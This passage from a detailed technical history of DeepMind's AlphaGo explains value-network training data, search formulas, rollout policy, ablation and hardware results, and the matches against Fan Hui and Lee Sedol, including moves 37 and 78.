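2. The supervised policy network played the first U − 1 moves for both sides, drawing each move according to its probabilities.
3. The program chose move U completely at random from the 361 points, and drew again if the move was illegal.
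4. The reinforcement-learned network played both sides from there until the game ended.
5. The program scored the game and stored one example, made up of the position just after the random move and the result for the player whose turn it was.

If U is 100, for example, the supervised network plays the first 99 moves and White's move 100 is random. Black is to move in the stored position, and its label is +1 if Black goes on to win.

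The first 100 moves determine only which position is stored. The reinforcement-learned policy plays every move after that position, so the game's result is a fair sample of the value the network is supposed to learn. For an earlier position, the result would also depend on the random move and the supervised network's choices, so it would not be a fair sample. Later positions would have a fair label, but storing them too would repeat the same label, which was the original problem.

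The supervised moves and the random move make the positions more varied, which is the reason Silver and colleagues give for both. The random move probably has another benefit, because a search constantly has to evaluate positions that follow a bad move, and strong players' games contain few such positions.

DeepMind collected just over 30 million positions in this way, about as many as in the KGS data, but with 30 million game results instead of 160,000. Nearly all the computation went into playing moves whose positions were never used in training. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017) report in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* that they needed about three weeks on four GPUs to play 30 million games for a similar collection, using their own reinforcement-learned policy.

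Training the value network then took a week on 50 GPUs. The network processed 50 million batches of 32 positions, or about 53 examples per position in the set. Because a rotated or reflected board has the same winner, DeepMind could also use all eight orientations of each position. The final error was 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on the test positions. The gap had shrunk from 0.18 to 0.008, so the network no longer gained much from memorising.

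The fall in test error from 0.37 to 0.234 is harder to interpret because the two figures come from different kinds of games. Self-play positions are probably easier to judge than human ones, because a random move often gives one side a clear advantage and a cut point as late as move 450 selects many positions that are nearly decided.

### Comparing errors between papers

Papers report value network errors on different scales, and some do not print the scale beside the figures. If a win is +1 and a loss is −1, a network that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 1. Some papers halve the squared error, making this baseline 0.5, and others divide it by four, making it 0.25.

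In their 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, Silver and colleagues divide by four. The 2016 paper does not state its scale, but the evidence points to halving:

- Its graph of errors at each stage of the game has an axis that ends at 0.5. Nobody can predict the winner of an even game after 15 moves, so without any scaling the errors there would be close to 1.
- On the quarter scale, the best test error of 0.37 would be worse than always answering 0.
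- The weight update above is the one that minimises half the squared error.
- Wu and colleagues, who set out to measure their networks as DeepMind had, include a factor of one half.

The table converts the test errors to the unscaled squared error on that assumption.

| Network | Training games | Test games | Printed test error | Scale | Unscaled test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 | Human | Human | 0.37 | 1/2 (inferred) | 0.74 |
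| AlphaGo, 2015 | Self-play | Self-play | 0.234 | 1/2 (inferred) | 0.47 |
| Wu and colleagues, one output | Self-play | Human | 0.354 | 1/2 | 0.71 |
| AlphaGo Zero's design, 2017 | Human | Human | 0.185 | 1/4 | 0.74 |

The 2017 paper lists its error of 0.185 next to the old 0.37 and calls it "substantially better". If the older figure is on the half scale, the two errors are identical and only the scale differs.

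The 2017 network solved the memorisation problem in another way. Its training error was 0.177, very close to its test error, although it had learned from whole human games. It also predicted the players' moves, and DeepMind gave the value error a hundredth of the weight of the move error. The network therefore learned mostly from the millions of different moves and little from the repeated results.

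The row for Wu and colleagues suggests that self-play training lowers the error on human games only slightly, to 0.71 against 0.74. The comparison is rough because their test games and policy differed from DeepMind's. Much of the remaining error is unavoidable, because amateurs often lose games they were winning.

### One evaluation against 100 rollouts

DeepMind compared the value network with rollouts, the method it was meant to improve on. The researchers took positions from human expert games and predicted the result of each, either with a single evaluation by the value network or by averaging the results of 100 rollouts. They tested four kinds of rollout, with moves chosen at random, by the fast rollout policy, by the supervised network or by the reinforcement-learned network.

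The value network was more accurate than the fast rollouts throughout the game. Sampling error in the average of 100 rollouts added at most 0.01 to the unscaled squared error, so nearly all of the difference came from poor moves in the rollouts, and playing more rollouts would hardly have reduced it.

The value network also came close to the accuracy of rollouts by the reinforcement-learned network, with 15,000 times less computation. That factor is about what one would expect, since 100 rollouts from a position with 150 moves left take 15,000 network evaluations, while the value network takes a single evaluation of similar size.

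Rollouts by the reinforcement-learned network estimate the same quantity that the value network learned to predict, and enough of them would give it exactly. Their accuracy is therefore a natural target for the value network. It came close to this target, so a single evaluation captured most of what could be learned from 100 complete games by the strong policy.

Those strong rollouts were too slow for AlphaGo to use in a match. At 4.8 milliseconds per evaluation, 100 of them would take more than a minute for one position if the GPU processed the moves one at a time. One processor thread can play 100 fast rollouts from an empty board in about a tenth of a second.

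### One komi

Because every training game had a komi of 7.5, the network's output is strictly valid only for that komi. DeepMind therefore kept komi at 7.5 even when it gave AlphaGo's opponents handicap stones, instead of reducing it to the usual half point.

Changing komi from 6.5 to 7.5 rarely changes the winner. Wu and colleagues found that only 0.78% of the human games in their collection with a komi of 6.5 ended in a half-point win for Black, the only result that the change would reverse. But they cite a loss by the program DeepZenGo to Mi Yuting, one of the world's top players, as a game where the difference mattered. One of DeepZenGo's developers suggested setting komi to 5.5 in the rollouts, so that their average with a value network trained at 7.5 would be about right for a komi of 6.5.

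Wu and colleagues gave their own network 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. If Black finishes three points ahead on the board, the label is +1 for every komi up to 2.5 and −1 for every komi from 3.5 up. Each game trains the network on the margin as well as the winner. A version that also predicted the owner of every point won 67.6% of 500 games against the same program with a single-output network.

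A network that predicted the owners without the extra komi outputs had almost the same error as the single-output version, 0.3537 compared with 0.3539, but the program using it won at least 60% of its games against that version. The error on human games is therefore only a rough guide to how much a value network helps a search.

### Predicting players who do not search

Another limit is that the network learned to predict the winner when the reinforcement-learned policy plays both sides without looking ahead, whereas AlphaGo chooses its moves with a search.

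Suppose a player's large group lives only if the player finds three exact moves in a row, and the game depends on that group. If the policy plays each move with a probability of 80%, it saves the group in 0.8³ ≈ 51% of games. The correct output for the network is then about 0.02, which means a nearly even game. A player who reads out the sequence wins every time, so the value under perfect play is 1. More training data or a larger network would only bring the output closer to 0.02.

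The error can also favour the wrong side. If the policy often fails to punish an unsound invasion, the network will overrate the invasion, because such invasions tended to work in its training games.

Search can partly correct this. Once it has followed the three saving moves, the group is alive in the resulting position, and the value network can evaluate it as alive without having to find the moves. The weakness remains in sequences that begin beyond the end of the search. Training on games by a stronger player reduces it, so DeepMind retrained the value network on fast games by the full AlphaGo program before the match against Lee Sedol.

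## The search that joined the networks, and the results of October 2015

AlphaGo chooses its moves with a Monte Carlo tree search that draws on both networks, rather than simply playing the move a network prefers. Silver and colleagues named the method asynchronous policy and value MCTS. It is asynchronous because the simulations continue while the much slower networks run in the background.

### Choosing a path through the tree

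For each move a from a position s in the tree, the program stores the prior probability P(s, a), the number of simulations N(s, a) that have gone through the move, and their average result Q(s, a) for the player making the move, on the scale from −1 to +1. Each simulation starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest score

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)),

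where N(s) is the total number of simulations over all moves from s. The constant c, which was 5 in the match against Fan Hui, controls how much the search explores. The rule is a variant of one called PUCT, which Christopher Rosin published in 2011.

Suppose the search has run 100 simulations from a position, all through three moves that together have 75% of the policy network's probability. The other 25% is spread over many moves, none with more than 1%.

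| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 60 | 0.10 | 5 × 0.40 × 10 / 61 = 0.33 | 0.43 |
| B | 0.05 | 4 | 0.05 | 5 × 0.05 × 10 / 5 = 0.50 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.30 | 36 | 0.12 | 5 × 0.30 × 10 / 37 = 0.41 | 0.53 |

The next simulation goes through B, although B has the lowest average and the lowest prior of the three, because four visits are too few to reject it. (An untried move with a prior of 1% is given an average of 0 and scores 0.50, so the search does not try it yet.) If the simulation leaves B's average at 0.05, B's score drops to 0.47 and the search turns to C.

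When two moves have the same average, the rule gives them visits roughly in proportion to their priors, so A would get about eight times as many as B. The bonuses shrink as visits accumulate, so the choice of move depends increasingly on the averages. Plain UCT would use its first 250 or so simulations to try every legal move once, whereas AlphaGo's rule concentrates them on moves to which the policy network gives high probabilities.

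The saving becomes a drawback when the network gives a good move a very low prior, because the search may run thousands of simulations before it first tries that move. AlphaGo reduces this risk by flattening the policy network's probabilities before it stores them. It raises each one to the power 0.67 and rescales them so that they add up to 1. A move at 60% and another at 5% then differ by a factor of about 5 instead of 12.

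### Judging the position at the end

A simulation eventually reaches a position that is not yet part of the tree. The program judges this position in two ways. It asks the value network for its estimate v, and it plays a single rollout to the end of the game, which gives a result z of +1 or −1. The combined evaluation is

V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

with λ = 0.5, so each counts for half. If the value network gives 0.3 and the rollout ends in a win, V is 0.65. If the rollout ends in a loss, V is −0.35.

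The program evaluates each position with the value network only once, but it plays a new rollout every time a simulation arrives there. It therefore keeps two separate averages for each move and combines them at the end. Suppose 40 simulations have reached a position, and the player has won 22 of the rollouts and lost 18, for an average of 0.10. The network's single evaluation of the position is 0.3, and it gets the same weight as the 40 rollouts together, so the move leading there gets Q = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.20.

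The search then passes each result back along the path to the current position, changing its sign at each step because a win for one player is a loss for the other. It does this once when the rollout ends and again when the value network returns its evaluation.

### Adding a position to the tree

Once more than 40 simulations have gone through a move, the program adds the resulting position to the tree and sends it to the policy network for prior probabilities. During play, the program adjusts this threshold so that positions join the queue as fast as the GPUs can process them.

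Waiting several milliseconds for the policy network would hold up the simulations, so the program uses placeholder priors from a simple linear predictor, the tree policy, until the network's priors replace them. DeepMind's 2014 search also continued without waiting, but it sent positions to the GPU in batches of 128. AlphaGo sends them one at a time, which leaves some of the GPU's capacity unused but gets each result into the tree sooner.

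AlphaGo runs 40 of these simulations at once, each on its own search thread. To keep the threads from all computing the same scores and following the same path, each one records three imaginary lost rollouts for every move it passes through and removes them when its real result comes in. Silver and colleagues call this a virtual loss.

In the example above, if B's four rollouts are two wins and two losses and its value network average is 0.10, its Q is 0.05, as in the table. The first thread to choose B adds three losses, which lowers the rollout average from 0 to −3/7 and Q to −0.16. The bonus also falls because the visit count is now seven. B's score drops from 0.55 to 0.15, so the next thread chooses C.

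### Ending the search

When its time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, but it searches longer if a different move has the best average, a precaution that had also helped the program Erica. After playing a move, it keeps the part of the tree below that move, with all the statistics, and continues searching during the opponent's turn. It resigns when every move has an average below −0.8, which corresponds to a 10% chance of winning.

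AlphaGo omits several techniques that were common in Go programs, including an opening book and rapid value estimates. Most Monte Carlo programs used these estimates to guess a move's worth from simulations in which the move came later. Silver and colleagues found that the estimates gave no extra benefit once the policy network supplied the priors.

### The fast rollout policy

The moves in the rollouts come from a third predictor, which has no hidden layers. It gives each candidate move a sum of weights, one for every feature that the move matches, and turns the sums into probabilities with a softmax:

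p(a | s) = exp(sum of the weights that a matches) / the total of the same expression over all legal moves.

This has the same form as Coulom's model of 2007, which multiplies the strengths of features, because the exponential of a sum is a product. The features are almost all small patterns of stones:

| Feature | Number of patterns | What it matches |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 1 | The move fits any of the response patterns below |
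| Save atari | 1 | The move saves stones from capture |
| Neighbour | 8 | The move touches the previous one, directly or diagonally |
| Nakade | 8,192 | The move belongs to a known shape for attacking a group's eye space, at the site of a capture |
| Response pattern | 32,207 | The stones in a 12-point diamond around the previous move |
| Non-response pattern | 69,338 | The stones in the 3 × 3 area around the candidate move |

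The patterns also record whether each neighbouring chain has one, two, or at least three liberties. There are 109,747 weights, compared with 3.9 million in the policy network, and each move uses only a few of them. A new stone changes only the patterns near it, so the program updates only those. The tree policy uses the same features and adds three more kinds, including the distance to the last two moves and a diamond pattern around the candidate move.

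DeepMind trained the rollout policy on 8 million positions from Tygem, another online Go server. Its accuracy of 24.2% is about the same as that of van der Werf's 2004 network. It takes 2 microseconds to select a move, which is 1,500 times as fast as the policy network's 3 milliseconds.

Silver and colleagues put less hand-made Go knowledge into these rollouts than the best earlier programs had, and relied on the tree to make up for it. As a simulation passes through the tree, the program stores the most probable move at each step, along with the pattern of stones around that move and the previous one. If the same pattern comes up later in a rollout, the program usually plays the stored move. When the search finds a reply to a local threat, that reply can therefore also appear in rollouts that start elsewhere in the tree.

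### Dividing the work

The single-machine version ran the tree search and rollouts on 48 CPUs and the networks on eight GPUs, two for the policy network and six for the value network. The value network needed more GPUs because it evaluated every new position a simulation reached, while the policy network evaluated only those that passed the threshold.

A rough calculation shows that network evaluations were much rarer than rollouts. Forty threads at 1,000 rollouts per second each give at most about 40,000 per second. If the value network takes 4.8 milliseconds, the time measured for the policy network, six GPUs evaluate about 1,250 positions per second. There are then about 32 rollouts for each value network evaluation and about a hundred for each policy network evaluation.

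A distributed version ran the same algorithm on many computers. One master machine stored the whole search tree, chose the paths through it, and sent the positions at the ends of those paths to other machines for rollouts and network evaluations. The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Even so, according to Silver and colleagues, it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov.

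### Results against other programs

DeepMind tested the single-machine version of AlphaGo in a tournament against Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GNU Go. Each program had up to five seconds per move. AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. The one loss was probably to Zen, since AlphaGo's win rate rounds to 99% against Zen and 100% against each of the others.

Each opponent ran on the best hardware it could use, but none could use GPUs. Crazy Stone had 32 CPUs and Zen had eight. The results therefore compare whole systems, and don't establish how AlphaGo's search would compare with Crazy Stone's given the same amount of computation.

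A record of 494 wins in 495 games is also too lopsided to show how large the gap was, so DeepMind gave the opponents four handicap stones. AlphaGo still won 77% of its games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. Because White kept the full komi, the four stones were worth three extra moves instead of the usual three and a half.

Handicap stones raised Crazy Stone's Elo rating from 1929 to 2526, Zen's from 1888 to 2413 and Pachi's from 1298 to 1756. AlphaGo was rated 2890, about 960 points above the best earlier program in even games. At 230 points per amateur rank, the gap was about four ranks.

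### Taking parts away

The tournament also included versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Where the policy network was missing, the search kept the tree policy's priors.

| Version | Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | yes | yes | yes | 2890 |
| No value network | yes | no | yes | 2416 |
| No rollouts | yes | yes | no | 2177 |
| No policy network | no | yes | yes | 2077 |
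| Value network and search only | no | yes | no | 1655 |
| Policy network alone, no search | yes | no | no | 1517 |
| Rollouts and search only | no | no | yes | 1457 |

Without either network, the search rated 1457, about 470 points below Crazy Stone, whose rollouts contained more Go knowledge. Adding both networks raised the rating by 1433 points. The policy network playing without search rated only 1517, so the networks also depended on the search to play well.

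The policy network raised the rating more than the value network whichever was added first, though the size of each gain depended on the order. Adding the policy network to the bare search raised the rating by 959 points, and adding the value network after that added another 474. In the opposite order, the value network added 620 points and the policy network 813.

The version without a value network is close in design to DeepMind's 2014 search. Its rating of 2416 would have made it the strongest Go program in the world by nearly 500 points, but it was still nearly 500 points below Fan Hui's 2908. Adding the value network closed most of that gap.

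Removing the rollouts lowered the program's rating by 713 points, more than removing the value network did, even though the value network had judged positions more accurately than 100 fast rollouts at every stage of the game. That accuracy test compared the two on equal numbers of positions, whereas a search has a fixed amount of time. Without rollouts, the program relied on perhaps 1,250 value estimates per second, and its 48 CPUs were mostly idle. The version without the value network could use all eight GPUs for the policy network and still play its rollouts. The experiment therefore probably understates how well the value network could have performed in a program designed around it, and in 2017 DeepMind removed the rollouts altogether.

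The ratings also exaggerate how far apart the two reduced versions were. In games against each other, the one with rollouts won 61% (95% confidence interval 52% to 69%), which corresponds to a lead of about 80 Elo points, not the 239 in the table. Most of the rating difference came from games against weaker programs. The version with rollouts beat Crazy Stone in 98% of games, and the version with only the value network in 74%. Perhaps the value network sometimes misjudged a group badly enough to lose to a weaker player, whereas a rollout plays to the end and counts the board.

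The complete program won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only the value network or only rollouts. Silver and colleagues concluded that the two methods complement each other. The value network estimates, with some error, how a game between strong players would end from a given position, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weak players. Their errors have different causes, so an average of the two is better than either.

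### What more hardware added

DeepMind also varied the number of machines, this time with two seconds per move:

| Version | Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 1 | 2181 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 2 | 2738 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 4 | 2850 |
| Single machine | 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 |
| Distributed | 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 |
| Distributed | 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 |
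| Distributed | 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 |
| Distributed | 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 |

A second GPU added 557 points, the next two added 112 together, and the next four added only 40. With one GPU, the two networks had to share it, and the 40 search threads could not make up for the shortage. That version won only 38% of its games against one with eight GPUs and a single search thread.

Going from eight GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added 250 points, or about 56 for each doubling of the GPUs. The distributed version won 77% of its games against the single machine, close to the 81% that the base-10 Elo formula predicts for a 250-point lead. The formula printed in the paper would predict 65%, which is further evidence that it contains a notation error.

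Going from 176 GPUs to 280 raised the rating by 28 points. The larger version won 53% of the games between the two, with a confidence interval from 39% to 67%, so it may not have been stronger at all. If the 28-point gain was real, it amounts to about 42 points per doubling. At 42 to 56 points per doubling, gaining one more amateur rank would have taken 17 to 45 times as many GPUs, or roughly 5,000 to 13,000.

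The study does not show why the gains flattened. Doubling the size of a search deepens it only a little, which gives diminishing returns in most game programs. Running many threads at once also makes the choice of paths worse, because each thread starts before the results of the others have arrived. The networks' errors limit the gains as well. If both networks are wrong about a kind of position and the fight takes longer to resolve than the search can follow, additional simulations mostly repeat the error. Better networks would reduce those errors at any size of search.

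Silver and colleagues list the eight-GPU version at the same rating for two and five seconds per move, and do likewise for the 176-GPU version, so readers cannot tell from the tables what effect the extra thinking time had.

### The match against Fan Hui

DeepMind invited Fan Hui to its London office for a match from 5 to 9 October 2015. Fan, a 2 dan professional who lived in Bordeaux, had won the European championship in each of the previous three years. *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016) includes an account by the referee, Toby Manning, who was treasurer of the British Go Association. DeepMind told Manning what he would be refereeing only after he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Manning played AlphaGo during the preparations and lost by about 17 points. He thought it was clearly of amateur dan strength but was not convinced that it was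 as strong as a professional.

Fan played on an ordinary board. Aja Huang placed AlphaGo's stones and entered Fan's moves into the computer. Each morning Fan and AlphaGo played a formal game in which each player had one hour, then three overtime periods of 30 seconds. A player who moves within a period keeps it, and a player who uses up all three loses. Each afternoon they played an informal game with only the overtime periods. Fan chose the time limits, and both sides agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count.

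AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan lost the first on points and resigned the other four. Manning gave the margin in the first game as 1.5 points, and Silver and colleagues gave it as 2.5. The larger figure is almost certainly right. Under Chinese rules the two players' scores before komi normally add up to 361, so they differ by an odd number. With a komi of 7.5, White can therefore win by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5 points but not by 1.5.

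The informal games ended 3–2 for AlphaGo, with Fan winning on the first and last days. He had expected to do better with longer time limits, because AlphaGo played quickly and gave him little time to think during its turns. In the first formal game he used his full hour and reached the last overtime period, while AlphaGo took about 45 minutes. But he won two fast games and no slow ones. That could easily be chance, because if his two wins had fallen at random among the ten games, both would have been informal 22% of the time. Another possible explanation is that AlphaGo had less time to search in the fast games.

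The games were less one-sided than the score. In the second game, by Manning's account, AlphaGo made a mistake in a complicated corner opening, but Fan did not take advantage of it. In the third, AlphaGo gave away a large corner for too little in return and played one move that Manning called "particularly crass". Fan then overreached and lost his advantage, and was so upset that he went out for a walk. In the fifth, Fan wasted a move at a critical moment and ended more than 20 points behind.

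Manning and Diamond both noticed that AlphaGo played calmly when it was ahead. This is because its value network was trained only on who won each game, not by how much. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by twenty, so the search chooses the safer move. Human players also simplify when they lead, but they cannot estimate the score and the risk as consistently. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, Fan described AlphaGo as "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall". He thought tiredness and the wish to win had led him into mistakes. Manning, who had expected Fan to win, said nobody could have told from the moves alone which player was the computer.

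AlphaGo's place on the human rating scale is based on this match. DeepMind anchored the scale to Fan's rating of 2908 and added all ten games to its tournament results, ignoring the different time limits. Eight wins in ten games correspond to a lead of about 240 points, and the distributed version's rating of 3140 puts it 232 points ahead. With only ten games, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from about 49% to 94%, which corresponds to anything from no lead to nearly 500 points. The comparisons among the programs are based on far more games.

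DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016, when it also announced a coming match in Seoul against Lee Sedol, whom Silver and Hassabis described as the top player of the past decade. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who studied the games for Diamond's journal, thought AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but doubted that it could match the world's best. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had led the work that solved draughts, called the result "not yet a Deep Blue moment". Chess computers had started to beat grandmasters regularly in 1989, eight years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee Sedol, but that with more work and computing power AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two.

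## The stronger version that played Lee Sedol, March 2016

Lee Sedol and other professionals had only AlphaGo's games against Fan Hui to go by when they forecast the result of the match in Seoul. Lee was a 9 dan professional with 18 international titles. In a statement carried by AFP's *Game over?* (2016), he said he had heard that the program was "surprisingly strong and getting stronger" but was confident that he could win "at least this time". According to WGBH's *After three losses, master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), he expected to win all five games or lose only one. Professionals who replayed the October games had found mistakes in them, especially in AlphaGo's handling of the board as a whole.

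The forecast was reasonable for the program they had studied, but the October games were a poor guide to the one Lee would meet. AlphaGo plays for the highest probability of winning, regardless of margin, so its slack moves in won positions were little evidence of how well it could play under pressure. DeepMind had also rebuilt much of the program in the five months between the matches. It did not disclose the changes until October 2017, in the AlphaGo Zero paper, which names the two versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee and describes their differences in one paragraph.

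### What DeepMind changed

| | AlphaGo Fan, October 2015 | AlphaGo Lee, March 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Games that trained the value network | Played by the policy network without search | Fast games by the full program, repeated several times |
| Filters per convolutional layer | 192 | 256 |
| Length of training | 340 million steps for the policy network, 50 million for the value network | Longer, by an unpublished amount |
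| Chips for the networks | 176 GPUs | 48 TPUs |

The October value network had learned to predict who would win if two players without search finished the game, so it misjudged positions that depend on an exact sequence of moves. For the earlier example of a group that lives only if its owner finds three exact moves in a row, it would learn a value of about 0.02. DeepMind trained the March value network on the results of fast games that the full AlphaGo, including search, played against itself. If the search finds each of the three moves 99% of the time, it saves the group in 97% of games, and the network learns a value of about 0.94.

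DeepMind then repeated the process. A better value network made the search stronger, the stronger search played better games, and the results of those games trained the next value network. The October version had no such loop, because the policy that generated its training games did not search and so could gain little from a better value network.

These games took a lot of computation to generate. The policy network chooses a move with one evaluation, so generating 30 million games with a search of only 100 evaluations per move would have taken about 100 times as much computation as using the policy network alone. Silver and colleagues do not give the number of games, the time per move or the number of repetitions, but they say that training AlphaGo Lee took several months.

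The larger networks involved a trade-off between accuracy and speed. In the October tests, a policy network with 256 filters was clearly stronger on its own than the 192-filter version, but it was slower to evaluate, which cancelled most of that gain during search. If the inputs and the other layers stayed the same, the wider network had about 6.8 million weights, compared with 3.9 million for the narrower one. Longer training carried little risk of overfitting for the value network, which had hardly begun to memorise its training games in October.

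The tensor processing unit (TPU) is a chip Google designed for neural-network calculations. The 48 TPUs evaluated the networks faster during the search than the October hardware had, which made the larger networks practical and eased the shortage of value estimates. Outsiders did not yet know about the chips. In slides for a talk at the University of Alberta (2016), prepared between the fourth and fifth games, the computer scientist Martin Müller still listed about 1,200 CPUs and 200 GPUs, close to the October configuration.

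Faster hardware probably explains only a small part of the improvement. In the October tests, the first few GPUs mattered a great deal, but beyond eight GPUs each doubling added only 42 to 56 Elo points on average. At that rate, ten times the speed would have added about 140 to 190 points. The two versions were 595 points apart (3,739 and 3,144) in the ratings DeepMind published in 2017, so most of the gain seems to have come from better networks.

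DeepMind has not published tests that add the changes one at a time, as it did for the parts of the October program, so how much each contributed is unknown. In 2016 DeepMind also credited an improved search, but the paragraph on AlphaGo Lee does not mention one.

### DeepMind's estimates in 2016

DeepMind first compared the two versions in handicap stones. Aja Huang gave a talk at Leiden University on 29 June 2016, and a forum member summarised the recording in a thread started by wineandgolover (2016), in *AlphaGo "Bug" Is Fixed*. Huang showed a rating graph for version 18, which had played Lee, and version 13, which had played Fan. Version 18 was three to four stones stronger, meaning that it could give the older version that many handicap stones and still win more than half the games. (Huang also corrected the 2016 paper, where a policy accuracy printed as 24% should have been 30%. The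 only figure that fits is the one for the fast rollout policy.)

The estimate of three to four stones agrees with the later published gap of 595 points if the value of a stone is taken from DeepMind's October tournament. Four handicap stones there raised the ratings of Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi by 458 to 597 points, so 595 points corresponds to about four stones. At 230 points per amateur rank, however, three to four stones would be 690 to 920 points, which is more than the published gap.

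The ratings agree less well. The 2016 graph's scale ran to 4,500, so DeepMind apparently rated the March version above 4,000, but gave it 3,739 a year later. When DeepMind showed the graph in other talks that year, it warned that the ratings relied on self-play. Two versions of one program share many blind spots, so a modest improvement can decide nearly every game between them. A different kind of opponent may steer the game into positions that both versions misjudge. Silver and colleagues added the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to the 2017 ratings because the numbers would otherwise have been "unrealistically high".

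That correction relies on very few games. Four wins in five correspond to a lead of about 240 Elo points, but the 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 28% to 99%.

In June 2016 a rumour spread among Go players that the newest AlphaGo could give four stones to the version that had beaten Lee. Members of a Go forum debated it in *Is AlphaGo already four stones stronger?*, and the summary of Huang's talk attributes it to a misreading of his graph, which compares the Lee version with the Fan version. Huang did not say in Leiden how much the program had improved since March. At the US Go Congress a month later, he showed a graph of AlphaGo improving by about one rank a month. According to the American Go E-Journal (2016), he said AlphaGo might now be able to give a professional two stones.

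### The match

Lee and AlphaGo played five games between 9 and 15 March 2016 for a prize of one million dollars. Each side had two hours per game and then three overtime periods of 60 seconds, twice the time in the formal games against Fan. They again played under Chinese rules with a komi of 7.5.

| Game | Date | AlphaGo's colour | Winner | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 March | White | AlphaGo | 186 |
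| 2 | 10 March | Black | AlphaGo | 211 |
| 3 | 12 March | White | AlphaGo | 176 |
| 4 | 13 March | Black | Lee Sedol | 180 |
| 5 | 15 March | White | AlphaGo | 280 |

The loser resigned in every game. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) summarises each game and quotes professional commentators on all but the first. Michael Redmond, an American 9 dan professional, thought Lee had departed from his usual style in the first two games to look for a weakness. In the third, Lee returned to his own style and started a large, all-or-nothing ko fight. Ko fights are hard for a program because their outcome depends on threats all over the board, but AlphaGo won this one and with it the match.

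### Move 37

The best-known move of the match came in the second game. AlphaGo, as Black, played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opposing stone to press it towards the edge. Lee's stone was on the fourth line from the side, so AlphaGo's was on the fifth. Players usually avoid a shoulder hit that high because it lets the opponent take secure territory along the fourth line. Commentators at first thought the move was a mistake. Lee took more than 12 minutes to answer it, according to Dean's *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026), and later said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

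Google put the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, explains that the figure comes from the policy network that DeepMind trained on human moves. It is therefore that network's estimate of how strong amateurs on KGS would play, and nobody had counted how many players would choose the move. (IT Brew describes it as 1 in 10,000 human players.)

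A program that always played the policy network's first choice would never have played move 37. AlphaGo's search uses the network's probabilities only to decide how soon and how often to examine each move. It flattens them, which raises a probability of 1 in 10,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000, depending on how the network spreads the rest. If the favourite has a prior of 60% and an average result of 0.1, and all other moves are ignored, a search with the settings from the Fan Hui match first tries the unlikely move after about 1,300 simulations. Without the flattening, it would take about 51,000. Even one of the machines from that match could run tens of thousands of rollouts per second, so the search would have reached the move within seconds either way.

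From then on, the results matter far more than the prior. Under the same assumptions, after 100,000 simulations the unlikely move can have as many visits as the favourite if its average result is about 0.02 higher, which is only one percentage point in the chance of winning.

The averages came from the value network and the rollouts, which evaluated positions that could arise after the move. The retrained value network had learned from the results of AlphaGo's own games, where an unusual move counts as good if it tends to win, so it depended less on human habits than the policy network did. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, Silver said of the move that the program "went beyond its human guide".

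The move's contribution to the win is less certain. IT Brew calls it decisive because the stone later connected AlphaGo's groups. The Korean professional An Younggil admired the move but also praised Lee's reply, and he thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame.

### Move 78

AlphaGo had the better position for the first half of the fourth game. Then, at move 78, Lee, playing White, wedged a stone between two black ones near the centre. AlphaGo answered with a mistake and eventually lost. WGBH reported that Hassabis wrote on Twitter during the game that the value network had given AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at move 79, and that this estimate had dropped sharply only around move 87. AlphaGo was therefore relying on a badly wrong evaluation for about eight moves.

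Redmond called the wedge brilliant right after the game. He studied the position on the rest day and concluded that the move did not work, according to Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*. AlphaGo could have refuted it. In *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, players on the forum where the Leiden notes appeared suggested L10, a point next to the centre of the board, as the better reply.

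Google put the probability of move 78 at 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37, and Google DeepMind still gives both figures on its website. A popular explanation among outsiders is that AlphaGo had hardly examined move 78, a wedge, because its policy network gave it such a low probability. One guess in the forum discussion was that the unexpected move also left little of the earlier search to reuse, since AlphaGo keeps only the part of its tree that follows the move played.

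Both effects are real, but neither explains the mistake. Once Lee had played the stone, its probability no longer mattered, and AlphaGo could search from the new position. If Redmond was right, the wedge had a good refutation, so AlphaGo was also justified in spending few simulations on it beforehand. The program's mistake was failing to find that refutation after Lee played the move.

DeepMind's team suspected a software fault and spent the next day looking for one without success. Team member Ioannis Antonoglou told IT Brew that the "bug" was Lee's own ingenuity. Before the Leiden talk, Huang had promised to report the investigation's conclusion. His slide listed two possible causes, the horizon effect and a weakness in the value network, each with a question mark.

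The horizon effect occurs when the decisive moves lie further ahead than the search can follow. Suppose refuting the wedge takes four exact moves by Black, White's replies are forced, and each of Black's four moves gets 10% of the simulations that reach the position where it is played. Then only one simulation in 10,000 reaches the position where the refutation becomes visible. The others end in lines that are worse for Black, or in positions the program misjudges.

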